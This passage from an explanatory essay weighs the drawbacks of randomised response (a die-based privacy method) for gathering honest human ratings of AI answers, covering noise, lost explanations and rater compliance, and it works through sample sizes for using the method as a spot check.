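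This is a serious drawback for training, because developers usually collect only a few ratings of each answer. They could in principle train a reward model on the noisy ratings, since they know how often the die reverses the question, but they would have to pay for many more ratings. The method also doesn't collect explanations. A regulator who used it to survey AI company staff might learn that 30% had seen a safety problem go unreported, but not what the problems were.

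Raters must also believe that nobody can see the die. If a website picks the question at random and displays it, software that records the screen also records the question, and the rater is no longer protected. A physical die avoids this, unless the software also records through the webcam.

Some people will not follow the instructions, perhaps because they find them confusing or because saying yes feels risky even when it proves nothing. If a random tenth of raters always say no, the share of yes answers falls from 42% to 37.8%, and the estimate falls to 19.5%, slightly worse than the 21% the developer would have got by asking directly.

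Randomised response may be more useful as an occasional check than as a way to collect every rating. A developer could ask one random group of raters about an answer directly, and ask another group about the same answer using the die. In the example, the groups should differ by 9 points, which would show that people were holding back. With 1,000 raters in each group, that gap is only about twice its standard error, so the developer could easily miss it by chance. With 4,000 in each, it is more than four times the standard error.
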